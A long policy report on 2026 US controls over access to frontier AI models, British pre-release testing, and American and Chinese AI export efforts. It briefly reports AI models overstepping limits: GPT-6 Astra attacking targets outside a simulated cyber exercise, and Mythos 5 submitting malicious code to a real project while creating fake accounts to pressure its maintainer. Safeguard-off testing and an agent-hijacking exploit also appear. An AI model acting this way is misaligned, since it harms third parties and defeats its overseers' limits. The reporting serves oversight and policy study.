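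A control on weights would have had a firmer legal basis but little effect on the public, because the weights never left Anthropic's servers. The Diffusion Rule's entry for weights was still in the published regulations in June, though BIS was not enforcing it. Rozenshtein notes that a weights control would have mainly affected Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom Anthropic might have needed to repair the safeguards. American sanctions law covers some cloud services, such as those sold to Russia, but it exempts "informational materials", which may include a model's answers.

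Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, challenged the order in a Washington federal court on 23 June, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority. The department lifted the controls a week later without renouncing the power it had claimed. Its November rule on Chinese companies' remote access to computing power relies on a more conventional theory because it licenses the chips rather than the service.

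### Access returns in stages

On 26 June, after two weeks of daily talks, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list. The list had more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could also use the model. The Commerce Department was now judging whether it trusted an organisation, and no longer treated every foreigner as a risk. Fable 5 had more safeguards than Mythos 5, but the department kept it blocked, presumably because anyone could sign up for it.

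The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick attributed the decision to Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He could reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

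Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but causes more refusals of programmers' harmless requests. The company promised government testers earlier access to its models, a share of its computing power for their research, and prompt notice of serious bypasses.

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Public, worldwide | A few Glasswing partners |
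| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 American organisations |
| 1 July | Public, worldwide | A set of American organisations |

*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a return to the earlier situation, which is right for Fable 5 but not for Mythos 5. Although the export controls had gone, Anthropic was still "coordinating" with the government over when the other Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones, could have Mythos 5, so Washington still had a say in which foreigners could use it.

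### GPT-5.6 and the choice of users

OpenAI accepted similar limits without an order. In late June the White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy asked it to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release.

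OpenAI began by releasing GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved the companies, but OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that OpenAI had told the government about their participation. OpenAI objected to such a process becoming the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, cyber defenders and "global partners". It agreed to the process because it hoped for a quicker general release, which it then scheduled for 9 July.

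This was voluntary in that OpenAI could legally have refused. But its main rival had just lost its two best products for two weeks, reportedly after turning down a request to withdraw one of them, so OpenAI could see the risk of refusing even without a threat from the Commerce Department.

In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme for finding and fixing software flaws with private companies. A CNBC report carried by ChinaTechNews.com, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cites a person familiar with the programme who said it would let the White House decide which companies could have new models. A White House official denied this, saying the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official's statement is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's list of approved users for Mythos 5, though it may accurately describe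 the government's legal powers.

In August, the government finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Large developers had seen it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview and that a coalition from the left and right called for publication. Companies wanting early access were eager to join the government's "trusted partner" programme, but The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes widespread uncertainty about how to get in.

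Anthropic also still makes its own decisions about who gets access. In October it introduced three levels of access for security professionals, who can apply for the one that suits their work, and moved the Glasswing partners into one of them. The government's influence is therefore strongest around a model's first release, when a few weeks of early access gives a bank or power company time to repair its systems before attackers have the same tool.

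### Allied governments and foreign customers

The order came days before the leaders of the Group of Seven (G7) met in Evian, France, with AI on the agenda. The European Commission accepted that powerful models might need restrictions but said these should not discriminate against partners. *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, doubted that Washington had any partner more trustworthy than Europe. The EU had been about to join Pax Silica, an American supply-chain programme, but the order did not exempt it.

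France tried to regain access to the models and to depend on them less. President Emmanuel Macron used the summit to press for European access through "trusted partners" and discussed options with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Bloomberg Law's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). A day earlier, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu had announced that the civil service would adopt a tool based on models from the French developer Mistral. Lecornu said France could not rely on the goodwill of partners who could cut off access.

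Lecornu also said that a French company would replace the American firm Palantir at France's domestic intelligence agency, but Palantir answered that its contract, renewed in late 2025 for several years, remained fully in effect (Bergen and Nussbaum, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies*). The civil service tool can hardly have been devised in the four days after the order, so the cut-off probably gave Lecornu a better argument for a plan he already had.

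Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the ban showed the danger of relying too heavily on certain models. Earlier in the year he had proposed that Canada, Britain, European countries, Japan and South Korea share computing power and bargain together, using their companies' positions in the chip supply chain. South Korea and Japan make parts that American AI companies need, so the group could withhold them in return. The group would take years to organise, and its prospective members disagree about how much to spend.

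There is little commercial evidence of a shift. Cohere, a Canadian developer, reported a "huge" amount of interest after the order but gave no figures. Mistral was in talks to nearly double its valuation to €20 billion, but Bloomberg had reported those talks before the order. European developers also depend on American chips and cloud services, as eWeek's *Europe's AI Sovereignty Push Gains Urgency After Anthropic Restrictions* notes. If a ministry moved from Claude to a Mistral model in an American-owned data centre, Washington could still cut off its access to the data centre.

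Many customers can protect themselves more cheaply by keeping a second supplier. Florian Douetteau, head of the French company Dataiku, said no reasonable business could now rely on a single model from another country. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every place where their software called the blocked models and to prepare a replacement. During the shutdown, customers could switch to another Claude model, so most lost time and quality but could keep working.

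An open-weight model offers better protection, because a customer with its own copy can keep running it whatever the developer's government decides, and this benefits China's developers. On 17 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which largely matched Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Sacks, who had defended the order against Anthropic a month before, warned that the rest of the world would not "play by our rules" if the United States slowed itself down. There is little direct evidence that the June order made foreign customers move to Chinese models, but it gave them a reason to consider doing so.

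### Security policy, punishment or statecraft

The Trump administration asked no foreign government for anything in exchange for restoring access. Britain could not have regained Fable 5 by changing a policy, buying American goods or dropping a Chinese supplier. All the known concessions came from Anthropic and concerned its safeguards and its cooperation with Washington. The order is therefore best understood as domestic security policy with severe effects abroad. Just Security suggests that it took the form of an export control because, without broader safety regulation, the Commerce Department may have had nothing to use except private orders to single companies.

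Some observers saw the order as punishment. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company would not let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance at home. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk". In August a federal judge called the Pentagon's measures "illegal and baseless" (Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth openly celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities.

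The government's request to OpenAI two weeks later is evidence that the order was not only a punishment of Anthropic, since OpenAI had signed a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. The request suggests that officials were worried about this class of model, whoever made it. But the government sent OpenAI a request before its launch and Anthropic an order after its launch, and published no standard to justify the difference. Hostility toward Anthropic may have affected how harshly the government acted, even if it was not the reason for acting.

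One part of the episode resembles the bargaining over chips. American officials worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. If Washington makes foreign companies cut such links to receive the best models, it will be using models as it used chips with G42. However, no such demand on the South Korean company is public.

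The order also conflicted with American policy on chip exports, since in the same months Washington was clearing Chinese companies to buy tens of thousands of H200 chips. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, could not see how a government willing to sell advanced chips to China could bar Britons from using American models. Washington can defend the two decisions separately, since a chip sale earns money and a hacking tool can do immediate harm. But an ally comparing them would still conclude that its alliance had counted for very little.

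The order was an impressive demonstration of power because one letter removed a product from the whole world within hours, while a country denied new chips can keep running its old ones. But a threat wins concessions only if the other side knows how to avoid it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* whether the unpublished framework even allowed American developers to share their new models with foreign governments.

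## Allied governments' early access to frontier models

The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of Britain's science ministry, tests new American AI models before their public release. In September 2026 news broke that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. Seventeen days later *The Telegraph* reported that the White House had changed its mind. Britain still has no treaty that entitles it to early access.

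### How Britain gets its access

Britain set up AISI in November 2023, the same month it hosted the first international summit on AI safety. At the summit, leading developers agreed that governments should test their models before release. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. Both companies signed memorandums with the British government in 2025, but neither document is legally binding.

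For a while British and American testers worked together, and in late 2024 they tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In July 2026 Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, told Parliament that AISI had received early access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. He added that legislation might eventually form part of the government's approach, but Britain has not announced compulsory testing.

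### Testing with the safeguards off

AISI gets deeper access than customers do, as well as earlier access. When a public model declines to help with a cyberattack, a tester cannot tell whether it would have been able to. Developers therefore give the institute versions with fewer safeguards. For OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, these included "helpful-only" variants, which do not refuse harmful requests, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. AISI could also read the reasoning of the system that monitored conversations for misuse, and it received signals from the classifiers as they ran. Testers can find gaps in a filter much faster when they see which requests set it off than when they see only refusals.

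The difference matters most for hacking. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Most such exercises contain a deliberately planted weakness, but this one had none and its designers had reviewed its security, so a model had to find its own way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI had disabled the model's cyber safeguards, which would hinder an ordinary customer, so the result measures what someone who stole the weights or got past the safeguards might achieve.

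A developer can provide all of this from its own machines without handing over the model's weights, and there is no public sign that any developer has given them to Britain. If a developer withdraws access, AISI keeps its test results and its staff's experience but can no longer run the model.

### What the laboratories get in return

Britain mainly provides expert labour in exchange for its access. AISI's specialists attack a model's safeguards and tell the developer what they find. Burges Salmon reports that the specialists found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in their work on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and that OpenAI changed its products, policy enforcement and classifier training as a result. Few outside groups could do the same. According to Bloomberg, AISI is the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world.

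A government test also gives a developer some credibility, but the developer takes a risk because AISI publishes unwelcome results. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports tests done before the model's public release in early September. The testers asked GPT-6 Astra only to complete a cybersecurity exercise, and other language models simulated the whole setting so that the model could not harm anyone. GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, and did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. AISI published the results on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release. AISI can inform a developer's decision to release a model, but it has no power to delay the release.

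### The September request

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had left the institute out. It supplied the model only to American organisations. Some of these were similar to AISI, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the *Financial Times* found concern in Whitehall and at the institute. In public, the Cabinet Office said only that AISI continued to work closely with companies including Anthropic, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026).

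On 24 September, Politico offered an explanation, reporting that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. In June the office, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the White House, had helped persuade OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg on 25 September, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Both companies declined to comment. Anthropic appeared to have complied. Whether OpenAI did is harder to establish, because AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September and OpenAI launched no comparable model until November.

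A senior American official told Politico that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners. The official said the United States tests first because the developers are "American companies", and that this is the policy for every new frontier model.

Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes agreements, announced in May 2026, for the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate models before release. Claims Journal's *Trump Administration to Ask AI Firms to Voluntarily Submit Models* (2026) reports that in June Trump signed an executive order on voluntary testing, which would give American agencies up to 30 days with a model before organisations outside the government received it. Read literally, "organisations outside the government" includes Britain's AI Security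 Institute (AISI). But AISI had helped to test Fable 5 before its launch in June, and by July it was evaluating Mythos 5, which Anthropic was then supplying mainly to American organisations. If Washington had a rule restricting early access to every model, it had not stopped Britain from getting these two.

### What Britain has now

On 11 October *The Telegraph* reported that American developers could again give AISI their models before release. Reuters relayed the report, but the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) credits the reversal to private lobbying by Narayan and lists Google DeepMind among the companies whose unreleased models Britain could test again.

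Later publications support the report. The contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, which sets out the company's test results, has a section on testing by AISI. Mowshowitz's review appeared two days after the launch on 9 November, so AISI almost certainly had the model before then. AISI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 1 December, after the model's launch, but it shows that OpenAI was still letting AISI test the model with safeguards disabled.

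| Model | Launch in 2026 | Known testing by AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 9 June | Before release |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | None before release |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Before release, with cyber classifiers off |
| Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Reported in the system card |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | With cyber safeguards off, date of testing unpublished |

Neither government has announced a British concession in return. Trump met Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, in New York two days before Politico's report, but what they said about AISI is not public. Britain has kept calling for regulation, even if Washington hoped it would stop. The day after the *Telegraph* report, Narayan was due to say in a speech that the laboratories could not be left to regulate themselves.

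### Governments that want to use the models

AISI's access helps Britain understand a model, but it does not let a British hospital or bank use that model to find flaws in its own software. A small team can test a model in a few weeks, but defending a country's networks requires continuing access for many organisations. Most other governments have wanted this broader access since Anthropic revealed Mythos in April. Finance ministers and central bankers held crisis meetings about the model, and Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, considered the matter serious enough to need the attention of all his counterparts.

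The European Union got furthest in negotiations, but the June order disrupted the access to Mythos 5 that it had arranged for its cybersecurity agency. In September, after three months of European diplomacy, the model's successor also went to Americans first.

Other governments' cooperation agreements may be no firmer. For example, Anthropic signed a memorandum with Japan's AI Safety Institute in October 2025 on ways to evaluate models, but such a memorandum does not oblige the company to supply a model that the US government wants withheld.

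American officials can influence these requests even when no export control is in force. The White House denied in July that it chose who received new models, but *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the partner lists for Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, needed government approval. By November, organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for access to Mythos through Anthropic's expanded verification programmes (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A foreign ministry that applies still needs Anthropic to approve and, in practice, Washington not to object.

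Britain has the same problem when it uses frontier models for defence rather than testing. According to Butcher, the government plans to use frontier AI to protect its departments from cyberattacks. After the Zero Energy results, its National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. That will be harder if American organisations get the best tools first.

### Why a request was enough

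The White House did not need a law to interrupt Britain's access, because both companies had seen the June shutdown. Neither had a contract with Britain that would have made it expensive to comply with the White House. A developer that defies the White House might lose a product, which is a greater loss than the free testing and goodwill it gives up by disappointing AISI.

A treaty could oblige the United States not to obstruct agreed tests, or at least to give notice and reasons when it does. It would be difficult to negotiate because Washington would be giving up discretion over models nobody has seen yet. Britain could instead act alone and require developers to submit models for testing before selling them in the country. That would work for a product like Fable, which Anthropic wants to sell everywhere, but would do little for access to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering in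 Britain. A British statute also could not override an American export order. Parliament has more power over Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, though its parent company is American.

Britain's best protection for now is that its testing is useful. The laboratories get skilled work for free, and American users benefit when AISI finds a flaw in a model they also use. This may help explain why the request lasted only weeks. The protection is limited, however, because CAISI, the American centre, does similar work, and developers will need AISI less as CAISI grows. Burges Salmon describes how CAISI found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent and combined them with a way of hijacking AI agents, in an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day.

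### Whether America should test first

The American case rests on a real danger, since a model that can break into a well-defended network threatens anyone who has not yet repaired their systems. A government's first duty is to its own people. Every additional tester also creates another chance for something to go wrong. In July, during AISI's evaluations, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted but calls the incident serious, and it has since tightened the isolation and monitoring of its tests.

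That incident is a good reason to demand better containment from AISI, but a poor one for preferring American testers, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reported models acting outside the limits of cyber tests in 2026. The risk of theft is also a doubtful reason to withhold models from British testers, who reach them over a network. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told *The Guardian* that the companies' own security would not stop a hostile state from stealing their models, and withholding access from the British would not fix that.

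The stated aim is to secure American systems before partners receive the models. This makes more sense for partners who will use the models widely than for a few dozen testers. Many of the flaws such a model finds are in software that both countries run. If AISI finds a flaw and the developer fixes it, American users are safer too.

American agencies can test a model first without excluding Britain, provided the developer allows enough time. If they use their full 30 days and AISI then needs another 30, the release is delayed by two months, compared with one month if both test in parallel. A company racing its rivals is likely to skip the second test, especially when no law requires it, so giving American agencies access first can easily lead to giving it only to them, as happened with Mythos 5.1.

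The United States would then lose a check on its own work. Two teams with different methods find different faults, and AISI does not answer to an administration that has both promoted American AI companies and fought with one of them. In the spring, CAISI's director, former Anthropic employee Collin Burns, was reportedly forced out after four days. AISI is not fully independent either. It relies on the laboratories for access and might hesitate to embarrass them, though its report on GPT-6 Astra suggests it has not hesitated much. If both institutes tested models in parallel, with stricter containment, American agencies would have the same 30 days to prepare and would still get a second opinion.

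## The American AI export programme and China's rival offer

Since July 2025 the US government has promoted exports of American AI as well as restricting them. Its commercial diplomats offer foreign governments ready-made packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications, and public lenders can help buyers pay for them. Washington wants other countries to build on American technology before they build on China's. China competes with free models, Huawei hardware and a proposed international organisation based in Shanghai.

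### What goes into a package

Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order on 23 July 2025. Under the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), groups of companies apply to the Commerce Department with a "full-stack" package, which must cover five layers:

- chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services
- systems for preparing and labelling data
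- AI models
- security for the models and the systems around them
- applications for a particular use, such as health care or farming

The department accepted applications from 1 April to 30 June 2026. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires an American company to lead each consortium. No member, subcontractor or local partner may come from China or another "country of concern". Americans must own at least 51 per cent of the company behind the model, but a consortium can use a foreign open-weight model, other than a Chinese one, if an American company installs and supports it.

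At least 51 per cent of the hardware's value should also be American. This threshold is hard to meet because TSMC makes most AI chips in Taiwan, but the department can waive it.

The rules make one exception for countries that want their own AI industry. A foreign "National Champion" can supply the main hardware or the models, but only in a package for its home country. A consortium could therefore build a package for France around Mistral's models, but it could not use the same exception to sell that package in Morocco.

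### Thirty-three approvals and no known sale

Companies submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration (2026). David Fogel, a Commerce official, said this was three times the number expected (IANS, *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*, 2026). Officials also warned that the Commerce and State departments had too few staff for the work.

The department had planned to check each application within 14 working days and decide within another 60 days, which meant decisions by about 19 September, but it did not name the first 33 consortia until 16 November. Nineteen companies lead them, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026). By then the programme had become the American SI Exports Program, because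 Trump had told federal agencies in September to call AI "Super Intelligence".

*Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes one of the packages. Salesforce, a business software company, offers AI agents that run on its own cloud architecture and use both its own models and other companies'. A ministry could use such a package to answer citizens' questions, but it would not gain the means to train a frontier model.

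Approval puts a package on the "menu" that American diplomats show to foreign buyers. It also brings introductions to foreign officials, priority referrals to public lenders and, according to the American AI Exports Program's *AI Consortia*, quicker handling of licence applications at BIS. It does not guarantee a licence or a loan. The quicker handling became more valuable that week, when BIS began to require licences for chips going to many buyers in Southeast Asia and Brazil.

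No sale under the programme was publicly known by early December. A second application route opened on 30 November for companies that already have a specific foreign deal in mind. These companies need to supply only the layers the buyer wants.

### Public money

The executive order draws on several agencies. The Export-Import Bank (EXIM) lends to foreign buyers of American goods and guarantees loans from other banks. The International Development Finance Corporation (DFC) can buy shares in projects and insure them against political risk, and the Trade and Development Agency pays for feasibility studies.

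In May 2026, EXIM launched a scheme for AI exports, now called ExportSI, which it said would unlock "potentially billions in financing" (EXIM, 2026). Nextgov's *Export-Import Bank set to consider framework backing US AI exports* (2026) explains how it would work. If a foreign company bought American cloud systems or security software, EXIM could insure the sale or promise to repay the lender if the buyer defaulted. For a data centre, which takes much longer to pay for itself, EXIM could lend directly.

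The scheme also lets EXIM count some foreign components when it decides how much to lend. In an example on the EXIM website, this adds more than $80 million to a deal, or about a third. Without the change, the Taiwanese share of a server's value would reduce the support available for it.

The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports* reports that EXIM can have up to $135 billion in financing outstanding and has used about $34 billion of that. The remaining $101 billion would pay for about three projects the size of the $30 billion Stargate UAE, but EXIM also has to serve exporters in every other industry. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, is therefore right to call the programme's resources modest. They may also shrink, because Congress has to renew EXIM's mandate in December or let the bank close, according to *US Exim Bank faces December renewal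 deadline* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

### Whether the programme changes what countries buy

Microsoft and IBM sold AI services around the world before the programme existed. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the administration should use the programme for economic statecraft, not to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. *An AI Exports Program Without a Map*, published in the newsletter consensusdrift, predicts that companies will favour easy markets and officials will favour well-connected ones. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) recommended spending public money mainly in "swing markets", strategically important countries that attract too little private investment.

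The call for proposals partly addresses this criticism. Applicants must name their foreign competitors, and the department says it will generally prefer markets where American support could sway a choice between American and Chinese technology. But it can approve a package for any country, and it set no limit on the number of approvals. The DFC's plans give the critics some support. Bloomberg Government's *US DFC Targets AI, Minerals in Expansion* (2025) reports that the agency wants to invest in data centres and other projects in Latin America but also in Canada and Australia, rich allies that are unlikely to buy AI infrastructure from Huawei.

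EXIM can point to a better example in Africa, where it guaranteed financing for a national digital network built by an American company, Cybastion. According to EXIM, the guarantee was instrumental in closing the deal against strong foreign competition. A public guarantee can decide this kind of sale, though the network is not clearly an AI project. The new route for individual deals should give better evidence than the menu, because outsiders can ask whether each buyer had a Chinese offer.

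### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a State Department initiative to secure the supply chain for AI, from mines to data centres. The United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Britain and Israel signed its founding declaration on 12 December 2025. The Korea Times (2025) described it as an effort to build a "trusted" supply chain and counter China's growing influence. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August 2026.

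Members promise to reduce their dependence on vulnerable suppliers, expand production in trusted countries and coordinate on economic security. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the "Pax" in Pax Silica and Manila's Opportunity* describes a planned network that would link members' rare-earth mines and refineries, chip factories, ports and digital infrastructure. The network could eventually weaken the hold that China's export licences for magnets give it over American factories.

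A separate AI Opportunity Statement had 35 signatories by August. They commit to favouring pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Washington thus gained support for its approach to regulation as well as for its supply chains.

The benefits members receive in return are less definite. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026) reports plans for a "Pax Pass" to speed up shipping between members. In August the State Department launched a programme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (PYMNTS, 2026).

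The consultancy BowerGroupAsia predicted in *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies* that Pax Silica members would get advanced chips and relief from export controls. Atreyi Kankanhalli, a computing professor in Singapore, suggested to Fortune (2025) that membership would give Singapore access to the latest AI technologies. Eleven months after Singapore signed, BIS listed it among five countries with a high risk of diversion.

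| | Pax Silica | AI chips in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Founding signatory | Licence required, except for American-owned companies |
| United Arab Emirates | Joined January 2026 | No licence for the government and listed companies |
| Qatar | Joined January 2026 | Up to 300,000 chips through 2028 under a separate deal |
| Taiwan | Not a signatory | No country-wide licence requirement |

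Qatar had to negotiate its own agreement, which the U.S. Department of Commerce announced on 23 November in *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). The national AI company, QAI, can buy up to 100,000 chips, and American companies can install up to 200,000 in their Qatari data centres. The combined limit is more than eight times what G42 and Humain were each allowed a year earlier. BIS will monitor compliance with the deal's rules on physical security, remote access and customer checks. The department linked the deal to Qatar's promise of an economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion and did not mention Pax Silica.

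Taiwan has not signed Pax Silica, though it has endorsed the principles in a joint statement. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* nevertheless calls Taiwan perhaps America's most indispensable partner in AI and chips.

Membership of Pax Silica did not protect access to models either. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) records that the EU joined on 25 June, while the American order on Anthropic's models was still in force. Britain, a founding member, temporarily lost early access to new models in September.

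### OpenAI for Countries

In May 2025 OpenAI launched its own offer to governments, OpenAI for Countries, which it described as coordinated with the US government. OpenAI would help a country build data centres and adapt ChatGPT to its language and public services, and in return the country would invest in Stargate in the United States. The first project was Stargate UAE. In September 2025 OpenAI announced a service with the software company SAP for German public employees, which would run on Microsoft technology in German data centres.

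This resembles the government's programme, but OpenAI chooses its partners for commercial reasons and can sign an agreement without waiting for Washington to approve a package. However, OpenAI cannot guarantee that it can deliver what it sells, because a partner's data centre may need export licences for its chips and the White House can ask OpenAI to hold back a new model, as it did with GPT-5.6. A government that signs with OpenAI therefore depends on American policy almost as much as one that signs with the Commerce Department.

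### What China offers

China's most successful AI export is its free open models. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot publish the weights of many of their models for anyone to use. Researchers from MIT and the model-sharing site Hugging Face found that Chinese developers accounted for 17 per cent of downloads of new open models in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American developers. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, since one company may download the same model hundreds of times and another may abandon it after one try.

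Beijing cannot take back a Chinese model once someone has downloaded it, but China still benefits from releasing its models. Engineers abroad become familiar with them, some users go on to buy Alibaba's cloud services, and Chinese diplomats can contrast free models with American restrictions.

Chinese companies sell complete systems too. OpenAI warned in June 2025 that the Chinese developer Zhipu was offering governments in Asia, the Gulf and Africa their own AI infrastructure, with Huawei supplying hardware. OpenAI was competing for the same customers, so it had an interest in making the threat look serious. Huawei also sells cloud services abroad, including to the Saudi government.

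Beijing's diplomatic offer is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. It would probably be based in Shanghai, and China presented it as a way to share AI with developing countries. Li warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. That message appeals to governments that the Diffusion Rule had placed in its middle tier six months earlier, even if they object to China's own controls on rare earths.

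### Would countries refused American chips buy Chinese ones?

American officials and chip companies often argue that if the United States refuses to sell, China will. Mobile networks provide a precedent. Huawei won customers across Africa, Asia and Europe with good equipment, low prices and Chinese state loans, and many countries had already built networks with its equipment by the time Washington campaigned against the company.

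AI chips differ because China cannot yet make enough of them. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to produce about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly double the previous year's output. The 910C was then its best AI chip and performs about 780 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

780 × 16 = 12,480 TPP per chip

600,000 × 12,480 ≈ 7,500,000,000 TPP

If each of Qatar's 300,000 chips is only as powerful as a GB300 is on 8-bit numbers, at about 40,000 TPP, they total 12 billion TPP. A full year of Huawei's planned 910C production would supply less than two-thirds of what Washington has offered Qatar alone. Huawei makes other AI chips and may have exceeded its plan, but it would have to serve Chinese customers first. Beijing has increased their demand for domestic chips by limiting imports of the H200, even though Lawfare notes that the H200 is better.

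The few known attempts to export Huawei's AI chips were small. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would deploy up to 3,000 servers with Huawei's chips, but her office soon withdrew the statement. In July Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered chips in the low thousands to buyers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, but had not completed a deal. China publishes no total for its AI chip exports, so there may have been unreported sales.

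The argument is stronger as a forecast for the 2030s. Chinese production is growing, and a country that cannot rely on American licences has reason to try Huawei's chips, even if they are worse. But this supports predictable terms as much as generous ones. A Malaysian company that waits months for a licence may look for another supplier, even if BIS eventually grants it.

The claim is already true for models, because a developer can supply another million users without building a chip factory. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek had 56 per cent of the market in Belarus, 49 per cent in Cuba and 43 per cent in Russia, where American companies restrict or do not offer their services. DeepSeek's use in Africa was two to four times as high as in other regions. Africans can use many American models, so price probably matters more there than American restrictions.

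Supplying a country with American chips does not keep Chinese models out. In September 2025, G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen and served on chips from the American company Cerebras. In November, Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen as the basis for a new version of its Southeast Asian language model. Both countries already had plenty of American hardware. The export programme bars Chinese models from its packages, but its published rules do not stop a buyer from installing one later.

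### India's three sources of AI

India has combined American chips, Chinese open weights and models of its own. In March 2024 the government approved the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme worth 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion). By late 2025 the programme had made some 38,000 American-designed AI chips available to Indian researchers and companies at subsidised prices.

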